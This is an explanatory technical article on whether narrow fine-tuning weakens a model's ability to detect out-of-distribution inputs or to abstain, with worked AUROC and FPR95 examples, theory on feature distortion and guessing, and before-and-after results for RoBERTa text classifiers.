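# Does fine-tuning on a narrow domain weaken a model's ability to recognise inputs outside its competence?

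## What it means for a model to recognise an unfamiliar input

Fine-tuning is the further training of a general machine-learning model on examples from one task or subject, and is the usual way to make such a model a specialist. For example, a factory might fine-tune a general image model on photographs of scratches, dents and cracks in metal parts. The resulting classifier sorts those faults well, but an ordinary classifier has no label for "none of these". It divides 100% of its confidence among the three faults, so if the camera photographs a work glove dropped on the conveyor belt, the classifier might label the glove a dent with 97% confidence.

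A safer system would set the glove aside for a person to look at. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, a food classifier that receives users' selfies. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) mentions a food-sorting line where the foreign material might cause an allergic reaction. Engineers can add a check for such cases, usually based on numbers that the model computes, and fine-tuning changes those numbers. Published results conflict on whether this leaves the specialist worse than the general model at picking out inputs like the glove, partly because researchers test different kinds of unfamiliar input and mean different things by "recognise".

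### From base model to specialist

A developer makes the general model, or base model, by pretraining a network on a very large and varied collection of text or images. Examples include RoBERTa, a language model common in experiments on this subject, and CLIP, which matches images with captions. For each input $x$, the network computes a series of lists of numbers. The last list before the output is the input's features, $h(x)$. A final layer, the head, turns the features into one raw number for each of the $K$ labels. These numbers are the logits, $g_1(x), \dots, g_K(x)$.

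Two ways to train the specialist are full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the network, and linear probing, which trains only the head and freezes everything below it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares them. Linear probing leaves the glove's features unchanged, so the distance in feature space between the glove and any other photograph cannot change either.

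LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than either $d$ or $k$. For a $4096 \times 4096$ matrix and $r = 8$, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model, and subtracting $BA$ afterwards recovers it. The features still change, because the layer now outputs $W_0x + BAx$, so LoRA lacks linear probing's guarantee that they stay fixed.

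### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) input is the kind the specialist trained on during fine-tuning. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a kind absent from the fine-tuning data, even if it was common in pretraining. The glove is therefore OOD even if the base model's training set contained ten thousand gloves. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, also define ID text by the downstream dataset. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, use a similar definition for CLIP, in which an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the class names the user supplies. This convention makes the question worth asking because the base model may hold good information about gloves that fine-tuning could damage.

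In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues (2021) distinguish between unfamiliar semantic features, which vary with the label, and unfamiliar background features, which have the same distribution whatever the label is. A flight-booking assistant faces a semantic shift when it receives a request for meal vouchers, since none of its labels fits the request. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews faces a background shift when it is given book reviews, where "beautifully" still signals praise but "book" replaces "movie". Many real inputs combine both shifts, and Arora and colleagues classify them by whichever dominates. Papers on images usually call a background shift a "covariate shift".

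Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the familiar ones. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near-OOD and images of digits as far-OOD. An earlier version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defines near-OOD data as differing only in meaning and far-OOD data as also coming from an obviously different domain. In the factory example, a rust stain would be near-OOD and the glove far-OOD.

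The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs is less clear for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to separate the two by meaning, so they grouped the OOD datasets by how poorly existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet almost by definition, whereas on CIFAR-10 this is an empirical finding.

Several research fields study how models reject inputs, under different names. Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection both ask a classifier to label the known classes correctly and reject everything else. Yang and colleagues say the two differ mostly in convention. Open-set researchers split one dataset by class, for instance into six known digits and four unknown ones, and discourage the use of extra training data. OOD researchers treat one whole dataset as known and bring in others as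 unknown. Miyai and colleagues report that researchers working with CLIP no longer separate the two fields this way and now use open-set tests as hard cases of OOD detection. Selective classification is a different task that, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), deals with likely errors on inputs from within the training distribution.

A language model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Whether it should abstain doesn't depend only on whether the input is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). A model fine-tuned on medicine may receive a medical question whose answer appeared nowhere in its training data. The question is ID by topic, but "I don't know" is still the right reply. The same model may have learned enough in pretraining to answer a question about cooking, even though that question is OOD. Refusing a harmful request differs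 from abstention because the model may know the answer and withhold it.

### Three meanings of "recognise"

When the specialist calls the glove a dent, the fault could lie in any of three places.

The information might be missing from the model. If gloves and dents produce the same features, no later step can tell them apart. Researchers check for information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the features. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) probed RoBERTa for sentence length and word order at successive points during fine-tuning. A successful probe shows only that someone with labelled examples of the property can extract it, and the engineer at the factory has no labelled examples of gloves.

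A model might contain the information that an input is unfamiliar even when its out-of-distribution (OOD) score misses it. An OOD score is a single number per input, normally computed without any examples of what will go wrong. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave a CIFAR-10 classifier one in-distribution photograph and one image of a house number. Its top confidence was 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, so confidence was nearly useless for telling them apart. Negative energy, a different score computed from the same outputs, was 11.19 for the photograph and 7.11 for the house number.

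Even a score that accurately separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs helps the user only if the system acts on it. A classifier outputs a label however low the score, unless someone has added a rule that rejects low scores. A language model can likewise have an internal signal that separates questions it can answer from those it cannot, and still try to answer both.

To reject unfamiliar inputs reliably, a model needs a score that distinguishes them from familiar ones, and that score depends on information in the model's features. A model whose features separate the two perfectly may still answer everything, so a specialist that has stopped answering "I don't know" may not have lost any of that information. Uppaal and colleagues measure scores, Chen and colleagues measure scores and use probes, and work on abstention mostly measures the model's responses. Studies that measure different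 things can report opposite effects of fine-tuning without contradicting each other.

### Four common scores

For every score $S(x)$ below, a higher value means that the input $x$ is more like the ID data. A detector rejects $x$ when $S(x) < \lambda$. Engineers choose the threshold $\lambda$ using only ID inputs, typically so that 95% of them pass.

The oldest score in regular use is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It is simply the model's confidence in its top label:

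$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_y \frac{e^{g_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{g_i(x)}}$$

*Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) includes the classifier's confidence score among its baselines for detecting new kinds of fault, which is almost exactly the factory's problem. The score can still help separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones even when the classifier is highly confident on nonsense. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

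The energy score uses the same logits without turning them into shares of 100%:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{g_i(x)/T}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a constant often set to 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. Logits of (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) give the same top confidence, about 0.9995, but negative energies of about 10 and 5. If ID inputs tend to produce larger logits, as Liu and colleagues argue, softmax discards information that could help distinguish them from unfamiliar inputs.

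The other two scores ignore the head and measure distance in feature space. For the Mahalanobis score, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all the classes together. The score is then

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

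The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, with each direction rescaled by how much the features of in-distribution inputs vary along it. A small step in a direction where those features hardly vary therefore counts as a large distance.

That formula assumes that each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the assumption on real features and found that it failed. Their alternative rescales every feature vector to length 1, giving $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example $z_{(k)}$:

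$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10.

The split between head and features determines which scores researchers can compare before and after fine-tuning. A base model that has not been trained on the factory's labels has no head for them, so it has no softmax confidence over scratch, dent and crack. (CLIP is an exception, because class names typed in by the user can serve as its head.) The distance scores need only features and some ID examples, so researchers can compute them on both the base model and the specialist.

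The choice of score can matter a great deal. Sun and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10, with an ID accuracy of 94.21%, and applied several scores to it. The results below are averages over five OOD datasets. Better scores have a higher AUROC and a lower FPR95.

| Score | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.86 | 57.67 |
| Energy | 93.05 | 38.02 |
| Mahalanobis | 86.50 | 37.94 |
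| k-th nearest neighbour | 94.55 | 29.15 |

The network is the same in every row. Mahalanobis does better than softmax on one measure and worse on the other. Its average FPR95 combines results ranging from 6.02% on the iSUN dataset to 83.50% on Places365, a set of photographs of places. A claim that a model "cannot detect" OOD inputs is therefore incomplete without the score and the dataset.

### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

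Suppose the factory's specialist gives these scores to five photographs of faults and five of stray objects:

- ID: 0.98, 0.95, 0.94, 0.84, 0.62
- OOD: 0.93, 0.80, 0.71, 0.55, 0.40

AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Five ID and five OOD inputs form 25 pairs. The top three ID scores are each higher than all five OOD scores, which accounts for 15 pairs. The ID score of 0.84 is higher than four OOD scores, and the 0.62 is higher than two. The ID input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

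FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.62. Three of the five stray objects score above that (0.93, 0.80 and 0.71), so FPR95 is 60%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest ID scores. Raising the ID score of 0.62 to 0.82 increases AUROC modestly, to 92%, but cuts FPR95 from 60% to 20%. Some papers, including those by Arora and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, treat OOD as the positive class instead. Arora and colleagues report FAR95, the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the original ten scores, FAR95 is 40%. Swapping the classes doesn't change AUROC.

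Neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures how a detector performs with an out-of-date threshold. If fine-tuning made a model more confident across the board, all ten scores might move halfway towards 1. Their order would stay the same, so AUROC would still be 84%, and FPR95 with a freshly chosen threshold would still be 60%. But an engineer who kept the old threshold of 0.62 would now accept every stray object, since the lowest of them would score 0.70.

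Accuracy on the ID test set does not measure how well a model separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. If the specialist labels four of the five faults correctly, its accuracy is 80%. A second specialist could give the faults the same labels and scores but score every stray object at 0.60 or below. Its AUROC would be 100% and its FPR95 would be 0%, but its accuracy would still be 80% because the calculation leaves out the stray objects. Krumpl and colleagues also found accuracy to be a poor guide across 56 real networks. Scoring the detector by accuracy helps little either, because if one photograph in a thousand shows a stray object, a detector that accepts everything is 99.9% accurate.

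### Failing to reject an input and getting it wrong

"Performs worse out of distribution" can mean that a model mislabels shifted inputs or that it fails to flag them. Kumar and colleagues measured mislabelling and found that, over ten datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 59% accuracy on shifted inputs, against 66% for linear probing. The shifts were changes of background and the like, so each input still had a right answer. The results don't show whether either model could have flagged the inputs it got wrong. Accuracy is meaningless for the glove, because none of the three labels is right and the only good outcome is for the model to reject it.

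A model can stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs without recognising that they are unfamiliar. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and tested it on longer ones from IMDB. Accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 92.0%, but maximum softmax probability separated the two sources with an AUROC of just 66.2%, even though IMDB reviews average 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) and SST-2 reviews average 19, by Chen and colleagues' count. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy rose slightly, to 94.4%, while AUROC fell to 57.5%, not far above chance. In contrast, when a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was tested on a dataset from a different domain, its accuracy fell by 22.6 points, but softmax separated the two datasets better, with an AUROC of 78.7%.

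Whether 57.5% on Yelp counts as a failure depends on what the detector is for. The model labelled those reviews correctly, and most users want high confidence in a correct label. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) names the two standards. In new-class detection, every input with a valid label counts as in-distribution, however unusual its style, and a detector should accept it. In failure detection, such an input counts as in-distribution only if the model classifies it correctly. If a detector rejects an image of a badly lit dent that the model would have called a scratch, that is an error in new-class detection but a success in failure detection.

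Researchers disagree about how a model should respond to background shift. Chen and colleagues argue that it should reject the affected inputs, because accuracy tends to drop on them and a wrong prediction can have serious consequences. Arora and colleagues suggest that where the model performs well, it may be better to adapt it to the new domain than to detect the change. Yang and colleagues treat new classes as the main target of OOD detection, but for high-risk uses such as medical imaging they would have a model reject anything that differs from its training data. Whether a specialised model that responds less to a change of camera or writing style has improved therefore depends on which of these standards is applied.

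## Theoretical reasons to expect a loss, and their limits

Most arguments that fine-tuning harms recognition start from a gap in the training data. A specialist model is trained only on answerable inputs from its domain, so training never corrects its responses to other inputs. This is true of nearly every specialist, but to conclude that the specialist becomes worse than its base model requires further premises, some of which are weaker than they seem.

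### No label for "none of these"

For classifiers, the argument runs as follows:

1. Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$, averaged over the training examples. Here $p_y(x)$ is the softmax probability of the correct label.
2. None of the $K$ labels means "none of these".
3. The loss falls as confidence in the correct label rises, and inputs absent from the training data contribute nothing to it.
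4. Training therefore rewards confidence on in-distribution (ID) inputs and never penalises confidence on absent ones.

In the factory example, raising the classifier's confidence on a photograph of a dent from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on that photograph from 0.105 to 0.010. The training loss would be the same whether the classifier called the glove a dent with 34% confidence or 97%.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and then tested it on characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The network gave most of them a high softmax score for some digit, and their features overlapped with those of real digits. Adding a "background" label, with Latin letters as its training examples, helped only partly, because the features of many Devanagari characters still overlapped with those of digits. The missing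 label is therefore only part of the problem, since even with the extra label, the loss covers only the unknowns included in the training data.

The argument also does not show that the specialist will be overconfident, since the loss is compatible with either high or low confidence on the glove. It includes no comparison with the base model either. Linear probing uses the same loss but leaves every distance score unchanged. Fine-tuning would damage these scores only if it moved gloves and dents closer together in feature space, which is possible under this loss but not necessary.

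### High confidence far from the data

One proof goes further and shows that classifiers built from ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, must be overconfident on some inputs. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line drawn outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a steady rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others grows without limit.

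Suppose two logits are $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$ at distance $\alpha$. Confidence in the first label is then 73% at a distance of 1, 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 100% as distance grows in almost every direction, provided that no two logits have identical slopes in the regions that extend to infinity. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 slows this rise but doesn't prevent it. In contrast, a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on closeness to stored examples, tends towards equal confidence in every label far from those examples.

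The proof does not depend on how the network got its weights. It holds for a classifier trained from scratch, a fully fine-tuned one and a linear probe on frozen ReLU features, so it gives no reason to expect a loss from fine-tuning. It also requires unbounded inputs, whereas pixel values lie between 0 and 1, as Hein and colleagues point out. The theorem does not apply to RoBERTa because the model's attention and normalisation layers are not piecewise linear.

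### When every training question has an answer

The usual argument about language models is that they learn a habit of answering even when they lack the information they need. An early version appears in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an Alignment Forum post about models that imitate people. If the person knows more than the model, they rarely need to ask for information, so the model learns to ask just as rarely. It guesses instead, and acts on the guess as confidently as the person it imitates.

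*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) sets out a version of the argument that applies to question answering, which John Schulman of OpenAI had given in a talk. If the answer to a training question is already stored in the model, training on it teaches the model to retrieve stored answers. If it isn't, training still pushes the model to produce that answer. The model may only memorise it, which does little harm, but if it generalises, it learns to make answers up. The developer usually can't tell which answers are stored. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that training only on correct answers teaches a model to guess.

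Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this idea on Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta. They measured how familiar each trivia question was by how often the base model got it wrong in 12 attempts, and then fine-tuned three versions:

- One version trained on the correct answer to every question. As test questions became less familiar, it gave more and more wrong answers.
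- Another trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions. It increasingly abstained on unfamiliar test questions.
- The last trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but placed without regard to familiarity. Its rate of abstention did not depend on familiarity.

Kang and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model makes a "blind guess" when a question is unfamiliar. During fine-tuning, the model struggles to fit each unfamiliar example individually, so it learns the one distribution of responses that gives the lowest loss over all of them. It then uses that distribution to answer new unfamiliar questions. The experiment supports this argument well, but only for ignorance within a domain, because the test questions came from the same source as the training questions. It doesn't show how a model fine-tuned on medicine would respond to a question about cooking.

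Readers raised two objections in the comments on Goldberg's essay. One was that fine-tuning all the weights changes the information stored in the model as well as how it answers, so the model might learn the missing facts. The other was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, the model made things up less often after supervised fine-tuning than the base model did.

The pressure to guess also exists without narrow fine-tuning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Developers who optimise a general model for such benchmarks encourage it to guess before any narrow fine-tuning, which can then remove only whatever tendency to abstain the model still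 has.

### A shifted constant or lost separability

The argument about answering becomes more precise when written as a change of prior. Suppose that a model's log-odds of answering a question $x$ are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{answer})}{1-P(\text{answer})} = e(x) + b$$

where $e(x)$ is the evidence from the input that the model knows the answer, and $b$ is a constant that applies to every question. The constant acts as a prior, the model's readiness to answer before any evidence about the particular question. If the training data contain no abstentions at all, no finite value of $b$ is high enough to minimise the loss, so $b$ can keep rising for as long as training continues.

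Suppose the evidence is +3 for a typical known question and −2 for a typical unknown one, with $b = 0$. The model answers the known question 95% of the time and the unknown one 12% of the time. If fine-tuning raises $b$ to 4, the log-odds become +7 and +2, and the model now answers the unknown question 88% of the time, so it seems to a user to have stopped recognising what it doesn't know. But the log-odds of every question have risen by the same amount, so AUROC hasn't changed. A developer who makes the model answer only when its log-odds exceed 4, a probability of about 98%, restores the old decisions exactly.

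Fine-tuning could instead leave the constant at 0 and raise the evidence for unknown questions from −2 to +2. The model would again answer the typical unknown question 88% of the time, but the evidence for the two kinds of question would be nearly the same. The table compares these cases, assuming that the evidence within each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

| Case | Log-odds, known question | Log-odds, unknown question | Chance of answering the unknown question | AUROC |
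|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | +3 | −2 | 12% | 96% |
| Constant raised by 4 | +7 | +2 | 88% | 96% |
| Evidence for unknown questions raised by 4 | +3 | +2 | 88% | 64% |

In the last case, no threshold separates the known questions from the unknown ones well. A threshold of 2.5, halfway between the two groups, would reject 40% of the known questions and still accept 40% of the unknown ones. A study that only counts how often a specialist says "I don't know" cannot show whether the scores have shifted by a constant or the two groups have become harder to separate.

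Psychologists have long drawn the same distinction in signal-detection theory, which calls separability "sensitivity" and the position of the threshold the "criterion". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models. If $H$ is the share of known questions that the model answers, $F$ the share of unknown ones that it answers, and $z$ the inverse of the normal distribution function, then

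$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. In the table it is 2.5 before fine-tuning, stays at 2.5 when the constant rises, and falls to 0.5 when the evidence converges. Raising the constant moves only the criterion, $c$, from −0.25 to −2.25.

Real models follow this additive picture only roughly. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that attempts to bias language models' judgements of texts mainly moved the criterion and left sensitivity about the same. When a prompt stated how common one kind of text was, base models shifted their log-odds almost uniformly across texts, by an average of 0.18 to 1.40 depending on the model. But the spread of log-odds within a class was much larger in further-trained models (0.61 to 2.89, against 0.21 to 0.53 in base models). Training can therefore rescale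 the evidence as well as add a constant. Rescaling all the evidence by the same positive factor does not change AUROC, but a shift of 4 may then be huge in one model and modest in another.

Both kinds of damage are possible in a real network. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared two logits in ten language models: the highest for a token that begins an answer and the highest for a token that begins an abstention. The difference between them separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 81%, but the answer logit was still higher for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Removing the components that promote abstention flipped 17% of decisions from abstaining to answering but lowered AUROC by only 3 points. Removing the components that promote answering lowered AUROC by 17 points, compared with 7 for randomly chosen components. Nguyen and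 colleagues did not fine-tune the models, so their results don't show which kind of damage fine-tuning does.

The loss function doesn't settle the question either. In the worked example, a training question that the model doesn't know pushes its log-odds of answering upwards about 18 times as hard as one it knows, because the push is proportional to the probability of not answering (88% against 5%). Training can raise the log-odds by increasing $b$ for every question or by increasing $e(x)$ for the unknown ones. Another possibility comes from the random-label experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which the model's rate of abstention no longer depended on familiarity, even though its features may still have contained that information.

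### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can damage good features in a model simple enough to analyse exactly, $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The matrix $B$ turns an input into a smaller number of features, and the head $v$ turns those into a prediction. The correct answers follow the same form for all inputs, and the pretrained $B$ is already close to ideal. The training inputs span only some directions in the input space, while the shifted inputs also vary along others.

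If $X$ contains one training input per row and $Y$ the correct answers, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$. Gradient updates therefore leave $Bu$ unchanged, and the features in that direction stay as pretraining left them, whatever the head. But a randomly initialised head starts out wrong, so the head and the features change together until they fit the training data, and the features can move far in the directions that the data span.

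A two-dimensional case shows the harm. Let the correct answer be $x_1 + x_2$, and let the pretrained features be perfect, $B = (1, 1)$, so the correct head is $v = 1$. All the training inputs lie along the first axis. If the head starts at 0, fine-tuning by gradient descent in tiny steps ends with $v \approx 0.79$ and $B \approx (1.27, 1)$. Predictions on the training inputs are correct, since $0.79 \times 1.27 \approx 1$, but for the input $(0, 1)$ the model predicts 0.79 instead of 1. Linear probing gives $v = 1$, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning from that head would change nothing, which is why Kumar and colleagues propose linear probing followed by fine-tuning as a remedy.

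The theorem and the experiments it accompanies concern wrong predictions, and the same example shows why the theorem doesn't extend to rejection. Before fine-tuning, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both had a feature value of 1, so no score based on the features could tell them apart. After fine-tuning, their values were 1.27 and 1, so the distortion that made the prediction wrong also made the unfamiliar input easier to detect.

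Real networks also fit the theory loosely. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the features of shifted images moved almost as far. When Kumar and colleagues started from poorer pretrained features, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the shifted images, with 71% accuracy against 66%.

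Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found a related pattern in image models. They measured how far a model's accuracy on shifted images exceeded what its ordinary accuracy would predict. This advantage peaked partway through fine-tuning and then shrank, disappearing on some test sets, even though accuracy on shifted images was still rising. They saw the pattern whether they trained the whole model or only its last layer. Distorted features can't explain the last-layer result, because training only that layer leaves the features unchanged. This study also measured accuracy rather than the model's ability to reject inputs.

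### Activations and lost abstention

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, connect abstention to the movement of features directly. Let $h_\theta(Q)$ be a language model's final-layer activation for a question $Q$, and $W_U$ the matrix that turns it into logits. A score $S$ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly those logits favour abstention, and $EA(\theta)$ is its average over questions on which the model ought to abstain. For a base model $\theta_0$ and a fine-tuned model $\theta$,

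$$|EA(\theta) - EA(\theta_0)| \le L_S\,\|W_U\|\;\mathbb{E}\,\|h_\theta(Q) - h_{\theta_0}(Q)\|$$

Moving an activation by some distance changes the logits by at most $\|W_U\|$ times that distance. If the score $S$ is Lipschitz with constant $L_S$, it changes by at most $L_S$ times the change in the logits.

If $L_S\|W_U\| = 0.5$ and fine-tuning moves the activations by 0.2 on average, the abstention score can change by at most 0.1. If it moves them by 10, the bound is 5, which doesn't constrain a score that runs from 0 to 1. Abstention might collapse, or it might stay the same because the activations moved in directions that don't affect it. Large displacement is therefore necessary for a large loss of abstention, but it needn't cause one. Shen and colleagues describe the bound as "intentionally modest".

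Even the necessary condition depends on both models sharing the same $W_U$. If fine-tuning changes that matrix, abstention can disappear while the final activations stay unchanged. The bound also can't distinguish a constant shift in the activations from a loss of separability. Adding one fixed vector to every activation could make the model answer everything without changing the distances between activations.

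### Why fine-tuning might help

Fine-tuning could also make unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise. Training a model to tell scratches, dents and cracks apart has to strengthen the features that distinguish them and draw each class into a tighter cluster. A new class that matches none of the clusters should then stand out more. For example, if an unfamiliar photograph lies 4 units from the nearest class average and that class's standard deviation shrinks from 2 units to 0.5, the photograph goes from 2 standard deviations away to 8.

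Dhamija and colleagues found some support for this. In their digit network, unknown characters often had shorter feature vectors than digits did, as one would expect if the network had learned to respond strongly only to parts of digits. But they trained the network from scratch, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning improves on a pretrained model.

How well the specialist detects an unfamiliar input depends partly on whether that input's representation also moves as the clusters tighten. Every training photograph in the factory shows metal, so a feature for metallic texture doesn't help to separate the three faults, and the training objective does not reward preserving it. That feature might have been the best way to spot the glove. A rust stain is metallic too, so the specialist would have to recognise it by its shape or colour, which fine-tuning may well have made it better at distinguishing.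 The same specialist could therefore get better at detecting near-OOD inputs, such as the rust stain, and worse at detecting far-OOD ones, such as the glove.

### Where the predictions differ

If fine-tuning mostly shifts the scores by a constant, the fine-tuned model will accept far more unfamiliar inputs at the old threshold, but its AUROC will stay about the same and a new threshold will restore its performance. If fine-tuning destroys the features that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, AUROC will fall for every score, and so will the accuracy of probes trained on the model's features. If AUROC falls for only one score, that would suggest the information is still there in a form that score doesn't measure.

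Comparing linear probing with full fine-tuning also helps test these explanations. The missing "none of these" label and the proof about ReLU networks apply equally to both methods, so they predict overconfidence under both. Feature distortion predicts harm only when the features change, as happens in full fine-tuning, and the most harm when the output layer starts from random values. It should therefore affect a language model that keeps its pretrained output layer less than a classifier with a new one.

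The expected effect also depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. If fine-tuning sharpens the features that separate classes, the model should get better at detecting new classes that differ in those features. But it should get worse at detecting background shifts, such as from film reviews to book reviews, because fine-tuning does little to preserve the difference between them if the model can label both equally well without it.

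## Text classifiers before and after fine-tuning

Chen et al. (2023) and Uppaal et al. (2023) each fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and compared the same out-of-distribution (OOD) scores before and after. Fine-tuning made some kinds of unfamiliar text much harder to detect and others much easier. That pattern still matters, but the exact numbers are now mostly of historical interest because RoBERTa-base dates from 2019 and has about 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

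### Opposite effects for two kinds of shift

Chen and colleagues built eight pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Four pairs have a background shift. In one, a sentiment classifier trained on short film reviews (SST-2) receives long ones (IMDB). In another, a classifier of toxic comments trained on tweets receives comments from Wikipedia (Jigsaw). The other two reverse these pairs. The remaining four have a semantic shift, where a model trained on some news topics, or on some kinds of request to a dialogue system, receives text about others. Chen and colleagues trained all the weights for five epochs (passes through the training data), kept the best version, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

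With Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuning raised the average FPR95 from 29.90% to 80.95% under background shift and lowered it from 70.68% to 33.89% under semantic shift. The paper calls this measure FAR95 but defines it as the share of OOD inputs accepted. The table gives FPR95 for each pair.

| Shift | ID data | OOD data | Base model (%) | Specialist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | SST-2 | IMDB | 0.01 | 91.28 |
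| Background | IMDB | SST-2 | 1.54 | 47.78 |
| Background | Twitter | Jigsaw | 44.40 | 88.49 |
| Background | Jigsaw | Twitter | 73.65 | 96.25 |
| Semantic | News Category | Unseen topics | 90.14 | 58.16 |
| Semantic | AGNews | Unseen topics | 87.64 | 64.06 |
| Semantic | ROSTD (requests) | Unknown requests | 31.33 | 1.06 |
| Semantic | CLINC (requests) | Unknown requests | 73.30 | 12.26 |

All eight pairs moved in the direction of their group's average. A random score would accept 95% of OOD inputs, so the Jigsaw specialist was no better than chance at detecting tweets. Nearest-neighbour distance gave almost the same averages, which rose from 28.67% to 80.99% under background shift and fell from 63.92% to 32.84% under semantic shift. Softmax confidence, available only for the specialist, did worse than either distance, with an FPR95 of 88.94% under background shift and 56.89% under semantic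 shift.

Part of the gain from fine-tuning under semantic shift arose because the main experiment used the features of one special token at the start of the text, which represented the text poorly in the base model. When Chen and colleagues instead averaged the features of every token in the first and last layers, the base model's FPR95 under semantic shift fell from 70.68% to 47.54%, which reduced the benefit of fine-tuning from 37 points to 14. Under background shift, the base model's FPR95 rose to 36.00%, but the fine-tuned model's was still 45 points worse. This comparison somewhat favours the base model, because the fine-tuned model's score still used the single token.

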